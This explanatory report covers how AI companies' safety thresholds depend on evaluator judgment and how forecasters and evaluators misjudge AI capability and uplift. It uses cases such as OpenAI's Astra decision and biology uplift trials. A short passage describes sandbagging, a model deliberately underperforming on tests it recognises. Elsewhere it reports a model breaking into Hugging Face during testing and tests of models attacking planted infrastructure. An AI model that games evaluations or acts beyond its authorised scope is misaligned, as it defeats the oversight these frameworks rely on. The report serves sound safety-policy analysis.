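# Designing AI safety thresholds that tolerate systematic miscalibration in evaluator judgment

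## How an evaluator's judgment triggers a safeguard

In a frontier safety framework, a company that builds the most capable AI models sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it will add once a model has them. These abilities could contribute to very large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

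The basic rule in these documents has the form "if a model reaches this level, then we add these safeguards". Someone has to decide whether the model has reached that level, and tests alone rarely settle it. Here, an evaluator is any person or panel, inside or outside the company, whose judgment informs that decision.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A capability threshold specifies something the model can do, such as, to invent an example, raising a novice's chance of completing a certain laboratory protocol from 5% to 20%. A risk threshold specifies an amount of harm that a company will not accept, such as a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people.

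Estimating risk from capability requires further estimates, such as how many groups will attempt an attack. Suppose a model raises the chance that any one group succeeds from 0.01% to 0.1%. If twenty groups a year try, the yearly chance of a successful attack rises from about 0.2% to about 2%. If only two groups try, it rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. The model is the same in both cases, and testing it can't show how many groups will try. This is roughly why the Frontier Model Forum finds risk thresholds more direct but hard to apply reliably, and why most companies have settled on capability thresholds for biology.

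The danger level is the true level of capability or risk at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The trigger is the judged or measured value at which a company's safety framework requires them. The two could be the same number if evaluators were perfect.

### One decision, from tests to safeguards

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in August and September 2026 shows the whole process from an evaluator's judgment to a safeguard. The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels for each danger it covers. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

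Every covered model first goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a level. Staff compile the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out the dangerous ability. If all the scores are below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend nothing further. Even when a score is above its indicative threshold, the group bases its finding on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes a view on how good the tests were.

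In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a statement of the goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records the first finding on Astra. Drawing on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. This was weaker than a finding that Astra had Critical capability, but OpenAI acted on it by pausing Astra work that did not meet tighter security controls and extending automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after that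 announcement, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further evidence that came in over the next weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it then built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI declared that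 Astra met the Critical threshold.

Reaching that finding from those results took judgment, because the definition refers to many critical systems and the published expert work covers one browser and one operating system. The conclusion may well be right, and any error would be on the cautious side. But given the same results, a different committee could have asked for a third and fourth system first.

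Deciding whether the safeguards were sufficient also required judgment. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. Testers also planted tempting targets in a simulated environment to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Whether 91.5% is sufficient depends on how persistent attackers are and how much the other layers of protection catch, and OpenAI sets such pass marks case by case.

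Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. OpenAI halted part of the work and continued the rest under new controls, so in effect it was also judging when those controls met a standard it was still writing. It released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model the first to reach the Critical level.

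An earlier judgment about a different model was wrong in the opposite direction. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

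### The wording of the biological thresholds

For biological weapons, the decision depends on whether an AI system provides too much uplift, meaning improvement in a person's performance over what that person could do without it. Current wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1, April). OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the biological wording of the *Preparedness Framework* almost exactly. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document in May, it described the older framework as still the foundation.

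| Company | What the model can do | For whom | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | no baseline in the threshold itself |
| OpenAI (High) | give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | "novices" with a basic relevant technical background | unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
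| Google DeepMind | give uplift in "reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" | actors with low to medium resources | a world without generative AI |

None of these entries gives a number for the uplift. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged the same about its own members' thresholds, all of which described the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It wrote that because nobody has defined "significant", "developers must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable and how much should trigger further measures. It added that this subjectivity may make it hard to compare companies' safety benchmarks.

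Evaluators can agree on every number and still disagree about whether a model's help is significant. In a hypothetical study, 4 of 100 novices complete a demanding laboratory task without the model, and 8 of 100 complete it with the model. One evaluator calls the help significant because the success rate doubled. Another does not, because 92 of the 100 novices who used the model still failed. If the true danger level lies at a doubling, the second evaluator has let a dangerous model through, and the threshold's wording allows it.

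The evaluator's judgment also depends on the baseline. If the comparison group may use last year's AI models, each new model seems to add little, even when the total change from a world without AI is large. A fixed baseline avoids this. Anthropic's earlier threshold had one, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a comparison with the online resources of 2023, for attackers with funding and up to a year to work. The July 2026 wording dropped these details, so the evaluator has more to fill in.

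Google DeepMind calls this line a capability level, but the line refers to "additional expected harm", which is the probability of an attack multiplied by its severity. An evaluator therefore cannot apply it without estimating risk, which requires a rough idea of how many people would try. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly before its critical levels. These are triggers in the sense used here, but they can depend partly on expert assessment, and if the company judges that a model is still far from the critical level, its response may include updating the alert threshold.

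Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. Its policy comes closest to a measurable threshold for automated AI research, where it refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, but it has no equivalent for biology.

### Who makes the finding

At Anthropic, internal subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, what protections are in place, and whether the company believes it has crossed the thresholds. Colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what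 the company will do with the model. The company informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after the decision. It needs their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, found that the framework had improved overall but that its new governance section was thin, with continued reliance on internal judgment and limited outside accountability.

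At each of the three companies, a technical estimate passes through several people before it becomes a decision, and each of them can correct an earlier error or introduce a new one.

### How to describe an evaluator's errors

Suppose the estimate given to decision-makers is a 15% chance that releasing a model with its current safeguards will lead to a serious incident within a year. Companies seldom give such precise estimates, but using a number lets us see the effects of different kinds of error. If 15% is the true probability, then across many similar cases, 15 in 100 would end in an incident.

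Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an evaluator gives each of 100 cases a 15% chance of ending in an incident and about 15 do, the evaluator is well calibrated at that level. If 30 do, the stated risks were too low.

Discrimination is the ability to rank more dangerous cases above less dangerous ones, regardless of whether the numbers assigned to them are accurate. If two models later cause incidents and three do not, they form six pairs of one dangerous and one harmless model. An evaluator who gave the dangerous model the higher number in five of the six pairs scores 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would average 0.5. An evaluator who gives each dangerous model a 2% chance of an incident and each harmless one 1% scores a perfect 1, despite being badly calibrated.

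Errors can also be systematic or random. An evaluator whose estimates miss the truth by −4, −6, −5 and −5 percentage points has an average error of −5, which is a signed bias towards understating risk. Another evaluator, with errors of +5, −5, +6 and −6, has an average error of zero and is making random errors. Most people make both kinds of error.

A rule that acts on the estimates can fail to fire when a case needs stronger safeguards (a missed trigger) or fire when a case does not need them (a false alarm). If 10 of 100 models need stronger safeguards and the rule fires for 12 models, including 7 of those 10, there are 3 missed triggers and 5 false alarms.

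Log-odds are a better unit for bias than percentage points when risks are small, because an evaluator who is always 5 points too low would have to give a 3% risk a probability of −2%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 15% therefore corresponds to odds of 15/85, or about 0.176, and log-odds of about −1.73. A bias that multiplies or divides the odds by a constant factor adds or subtracts a constant in log-odds, so it has the same size at every level of risk.

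If evaluators always state one third of the true odds, a true probability of 15%, or odds of 0.176, becomes odds of 0.059, which is a stated probability of 0.059/1.059, or 5.6%. In general, they state a true probability p as p/(3−2p). The factor of one third is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. Evidence is needed to establish how far real evaluators err, and in which direction.

| True probability | True log-odds | Stated log-odds | Stated probability |
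| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −4.60 | −5.69 | 0.3% |
| 5% | −2.94 | −4.04 | 1.7% |
| 15% | −1.73 | −2.83 | 5.6% |
| 25% | −1.10 | −2.20 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | −1.10 | 25% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 | 75% |

In every row the log-odds fall by 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3. The gap ranges from less than one percentage point at the top of the table to 25 for an even chance. The order of the rows never changes, so these evaluators discriminate perfectly. Anyone who checked only whether they could tell the more dangerous model from the less dangerous one would miss the error.

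### Why bias does more damage to a trigger than scatter

Suppose the danger level is a 10% risk, and the company sets its trigger at a stated risk of 10%. The biased evaluators report a 5.6% risk for the 15% model, so the safeguards stay off. The same happens to every model with a true risk between 10% and 25%, because the evaluators don't report 10% until the true risk reaches 25%. All of the rule's errors are missed triggers, with no false alarms.

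Suppose instead that evaluators have no bias but a lot of scatter, and are as likely to triple the true odds as to divide them by three. They report the 15% model at either 34.6% or 5.6%, so a single evaluator of this kind misses it half the time. Relying on one such evaluator is a poor rule too, and it also causes false alarms, because a harmless model with a true risk of 5% is reported at 13.6% half the time.

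Scattered and biased evaluators produce different results once the company asks more people. If nine scattered evaluators judge independently and the company averages their log-odds, the panel misses the 15% model only about 9% of the time, because at least seven of the nine would have to err downwards. With 25 evaluators, the figure is about 2%. False alarms on the 5% model drop from one in two to about one in fifty with nine evaluators. Biased evaluators report 5.6% whether there are nine or 25. Adding more of them may even make matters worse, since decision-makers are likely to take such close agreement as a sign that the number is reliable.

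Repeating the assessment has much the same effect. A scattered evaluator who independently judges the 15% model three times has a one in eight chance of missing it every time. The biased evaluator misses it every time, and would keep missing its successors until one had a true risk of 25%. By then the company would have released a series of models over the danger level, each with a reassuring report.

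All this assumes, optimistically, that the scattered evaluators err independently. People who read the same test results, work for the same company and share a picture of how an attack would unfold may all misjudge a model in the same way. For that one decision, a shared error does the same damage as a bias, and averaging does not remove it. Over many models, though, random shared errors will sometimes understate the risk and sometimes overstate it, so some will cause false alarms, which people notice and complain about. A steady bias toward understating risk produces no such complaints, and a missed trigger looks the same as a safe model unless an incident follows.

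## Which way evaluators err, and by how much

Companies rarely learn whether a threshold judgment was right, so most of the evidence on errors comes from forecasting studies, which compare people's numerical predictions with the results of later events or experiments. Since 2021 forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI models would be able to do, but in 2025 they overestimated how much the models would help people with practical work. A company that applied the same correction to all its evaluators' judgments would therefore make some of them less accurate.

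### Capability judged too low

The case closest to a safety threshold comes from virology. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

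The panel's predicted dates were therefore too late by about five years or more for an event that its median expert thought would multiply the risk by five. A company that had planned its safeguards around those dates would have started years late.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to score a larger exercise from 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 experts and superforecasters. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers, including four about AI test results. On those four, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what AI models went on to achieve, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

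The four misses are probably weaker evidence than they seem, because all four depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who misjudged that would miss all four. But the tournament helps rule out general pessimism about technology as the explanation. The same superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

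Forecasters underestimated AI progress in other contests too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, were at the far upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

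The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, decades earlier, in September 2026.

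Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones, but the new rate held. Todd also read test scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny when in log-odds it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Each of those rises roughly doubles the odds, and five doublings take a model from 2% to about 40%.

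Some forecasters avoided the error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results with the predictions of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Their median forecast was almost exact on two of five tests, including FrontierMath (forecast 40%, actual result 40.7%). It was 7 percentage points too high on a test of software repairs, 13 too low on everyday computer tasks, and 20 too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

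One group of 421 forecasters accurately predicted FrontierMath scores, while another group, forecasting months later, guessed far too low. The 421 were mostly junior people in AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. That optimism doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because the respondents who gave later dates did about equally well. The 421 may have followed the tests more closely than the other group did.

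Even this group had trouble forecasting dangerous capabilities. It gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high that year, and OpenAI did. Many respondents had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. But the new rating was OpenAI's own judgment, so it is weaker evidence than a test score. The group's error on Cybench was also only partly about capability, because many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

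### Practical effect judged too high

A threshold for biological weapons concerns what a person can do with a model's help, and the best-known error in judging this is an overestimate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks they worked towards set goals without instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

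In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures. The last column below is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
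| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists, who knew the work best, forecast the success rates least accurately. There were only 17 of them, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the order of the groups was the same in most of Parry and colleagues' checks. But most of the virologists' error was about novices rather than AI. They expected novices to do well with or without a model, and the ratio between their median forecasts for the two cases is lower than the superforecasters' or the whole panel's.

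That distinction matters because safety thresholds are usually about uplift. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' forecast of 1.3 is close to this estimate, and the whole panel's 2.3 lies just inside the interval. So the panel was clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but only probably wrong about how much AI would multiply their chance of success. The error is clearer in percentage points. The panel expected AI to add 15 points, while a rough calculation from the trial's counts puts the true effect between a loss of 9 points and a gain of 6.

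The trial also doesn't rule out uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, overestimating by more than the median forecaster did. Because there were so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of participants with AI completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of those without it.

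AI gave novices a large uplift on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

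The two studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the difference in their results comes mostly from the tasks. Laboratory work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when a model's advice is wrong. Models often gave the trial's participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Anyone who predicted laboratory success from written test scores would have overestimated it, and many of the forecasters may have done so.

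Becker, Rush and colleagues found a similar overestimate in programming. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but it had increased their working time by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

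The developers' second estimate is more troubling for a safety framework because they made it after doing the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped. An evaluator who uses a model for a week and then reports how useful it was is in much the same position.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first were 18% faster with AI (95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new ones were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks from the experiment rather than risk having to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helps most. METR therefore considers the new data very weak evidence of the current speed-up,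 so the current gap between the speed-up developers believe they get and the one they actually get is also unknown.

People still report large gains. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and, depending on the question, producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group.

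A company could use self-reports like these directly to judge whether it has crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR notes that the company has polled its staff about their productivity, in one case surveying 130 people. In the 2025 experiment, developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If staff did the same today, a reported doubling would correspond to a true gain of about a third. The result would be a false alarm, which is much less dangerous than missing a real doubling.

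### Why capability tests read low

An evaluator testing a finished model doesn't have to predict a trend, but may still underestimate the model's capability. The main reason is under-elicitation, or testing that fails to draw out a model's full capability. Elicitation ranges from careful prompts to extra tools. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as a guard against underestimating what models can do.

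One cause of under-elicitation is a limit on how much computing a model may use per task, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models limited to 2.5 million tokens could succeed four times in five on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million tokens, they could succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

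The error runs in one direction because longer tasks need more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. The error is also growing, because newer models gain more from a bigger token budget than older ones do. A correction based on last year's model will probably be too small for this year's.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That would raise the odds of success about eightfold, enough to move a model over a threshold. An average run at the larger budget cost around $10, which almost any attacker could afford. AISI has strong evidence only for work in which a model can check its own progress, such as hacking and programming. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. It is still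 unclear how far the effect extends to biology.

Inadequate tools can lead evaluators to underestimate a model even more. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

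A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make evaluators underestimate the model's ability, but nobody can say by how much. Further training could bring out the hidden ability, but only where evaluators already have examples of good performance to train on.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about elicitation. The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compared the Code with what eight developers had published about testing their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using methods such as extra tools and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have used some, but outsiders cannot tell how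 far their scores understate what their models can do.

Under-elicitation also affects trials with human participants. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices using them, and in the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with AI access never showed a model a picture of their work. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, warns that such trials may understate a model's real-world effect because participants can be slow to learn how to use it. A determined attacker might spend more time learning, or already have the skill.

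Some errors make a model seem more capable than it is. A model that saw a test's answers during training will score too high, which is why OpenAI rebuilt its hacking test for Astra.

### The errors side by side

The last column of this table assumes that a company takes the judgments at face value.

| What people judged | Direction | Size | Strength of evidence | Effect on the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
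| Future AI test scores (superforecasters) | Too low | 9.7% average probability for four results that occurred | Strong: several contests since 2021 | Safeguards come late; missed triggers |
| Future AI test scores (AI specialists) | Too low, or about right | 24.6% for the same four results; close on most 2025 tests in another group | Mixed | Fewer missed triggers |
| A model's present hacking ability, under a tight computing limit | Too low | Tasks of 2 hours, against 14 with a larger budget | Strong for hacking, weak for biology | Missed triggers |
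| Novices' success in the laboratory with AI | Too high | 27%, against 5.2% | One trial with nine successes in all | False alarms |
| How many times AI multiplies that success | Probably too high | 2.3, against about 1.3 | Weak: the interval reaches 2.35 | Some false alarms |
| One's own speed with AI | Too high | 20% less time, against 19% more | One trial with 16 people; current size unknown | False alarms |

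The table has no row for the probability of a catastrophe, which a risk threshold requires, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to score the forecasts. Results on easier questions don't show how wrong those forecasts are either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions with known answers and how high they put the long-term risks.

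### When two errors meet in one risk estimate

A risk estimate usually combines judgments of a model's capability and its practical effect, so underestimating one can partly cancel overestimating the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one group a year tries to make a biological weapon and can't succeed without expert help. The yearly risk is the chance that a model can supply that help, multiplied by the chance that a group with such help succeeds.

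| | Model can supply expert help | Group with help succeeds | Yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This year, as estimated | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| This year, in truth | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Next year, as estimated | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Next year, in truth | 100% | 1% | 1% |

This year the evaluators put capability four times too low and practical effect twice too high, so they estimate the risk at half its true level. If the true risk is 1%, they report 0.5%, and the company misses a trigger set at 0.6%. By next year everyone has seen what the models can do, and the error about capability is gone. The evaluators still overestimate practical effect, so they now estimate the same 1% risk at 2%. If the company had learned from this year's mistake to double its evaluators' figures, it would report 4%. It would have done better to correct the two judgments separately.

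Two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute show that a conditional risk estimate can differ widely from the estimate experts give once the condition is met. In the earlier one, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI could match the top virology team. By the time Parry and colleagues asked their panel a similar question, o3 had done that. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the earlier figure without the condition, and three quarters of the panel gave 1% or less. The two panels contained different people, and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the answer. Perhaps the later panel thought the virology test mattered less than the earlier experts had supposed. Whatever the reason, a company that had based a trigger on the 1.5% would have relied on an estimate that the later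 panel did not support.

The results of the laboratory trial had a similarly weak effect. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing them, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though most of these people had just learned that they had greatly overestimated how well novices would do with AI.

### When a direction counts as known

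Before a company builds a correction into a rule, it needs good grounds for thinking that the next judgment will err in the same direction as earlier ones. Independent studies of the same kind of quantity and the same kind of evaluator should agree on the direction of the error, and someone should be able to explain its cause. There should also be no sign that people have since adjusted for it.

Hacking tests with a tight computing limit come closest to meeting all of these criteria. AISI and the testing company Irregular each found the effect on their own private tasks. The cause is mechanical, since a model that runs out of tokens can't finish, and the quantity is one that evaluators use. But evaluators can also correct the error by raising the limit. If a company already tests with 50 million tokens, adding an allowance meant for a limit of 2.5 million corrects the same error twice.

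The studies agree that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and Todd offers a plausible cause. Superforecasters were also slow to adjust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of them expected models to score 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by 2030. According to Todd, models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. People closer to the field seem to learn faster. Machine-learning researchers improved between the two years of Steinhardt's contest, and Todd reports forecasting more accurately after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025. A company with a panel of AI specialists therefore can't assume that the panel shares the superforecasters' bias.

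Forecasting next year's scores also differs from judging a model that already exists. An evaluator who has test results doesn't need to extrapolate a trend, so Todd's reasons mostly don't apply. There is much less evidence about evaluators inside companies. OpenAI has admitted that it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, but one admission doesn't establish a bias. Commercial pressure might cause one, but showing that a bias exists would require a record of errors.

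The evidence that evaluators err in a known direction is weakest for uplift. It comes mainly from one laboratory trial, with some support from the programming experiment and from a broader finding, mentioned by Hong and colleagues, that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science. The trial's participants were novices, so it also provides little evidence about how evaluators would judge a model's help to trained biologists.

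The forecasters have adjusted, too. After seeing the trial's results, they expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. That range is remarkably narrow, given that four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13% and that the models have improved a good deal since the summer of 2025. If a company lowered its evaluators' uplift judgments because the 2025 panel's were too high, it might be adjusting for an error the evaluators had already corrected, perhaps by too much.

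## Structured methods for getting judgments from experts

Before a company corrects its evaluators' judgments, it can try to get better ones. Specialists in fields from fisheries to nuclear power have worked out methods for choosing experts, wording questions and combining the answers. These methods are good at removing misunderstandings and random error, but they do much less to reduce a bias that all the experts share.

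### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Researchers began developing it when the Australian government wanted better biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it step by step in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The organisers first recruit 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. They don't try to pick the best expert, because experience and reputation are poor guides to accuracy.

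They then write questions that everyone will understand in the same way. For example, "Of 100 biology graduates with access to the model, how many would complete this protocol within eight weeks?" is much less open to interpretation than "Will the model significantly help novices?"

In the first step, each expert investigates the question and answers it privately. For a quantity, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the percentage chance that the true value lies between those limits. The limits come first so that the expert doesn't settle on a best guess and then add a little on either side. For the probability of a single event, the expert gives only the limits and the best guess.

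Suppose an evaluator's best guess is that 20 of the 100 graduates would succeed, and the evaluator is 60% confident that the number lies between 10 and 50. Other evaluators may choose different confidence levels, so an analyst converts every range to the same level, often 80%. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which widens the range to roughly 7 to 60. If the evaluator thinks that is too wide, they can change it in the second round. The procedure has experts state their own confidence level because this makes them less overconfident.

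Next, the experts see one another's answers under code names and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower, and doesn't push for agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst separately averages the best guesses, the lower limits and the upper limits.

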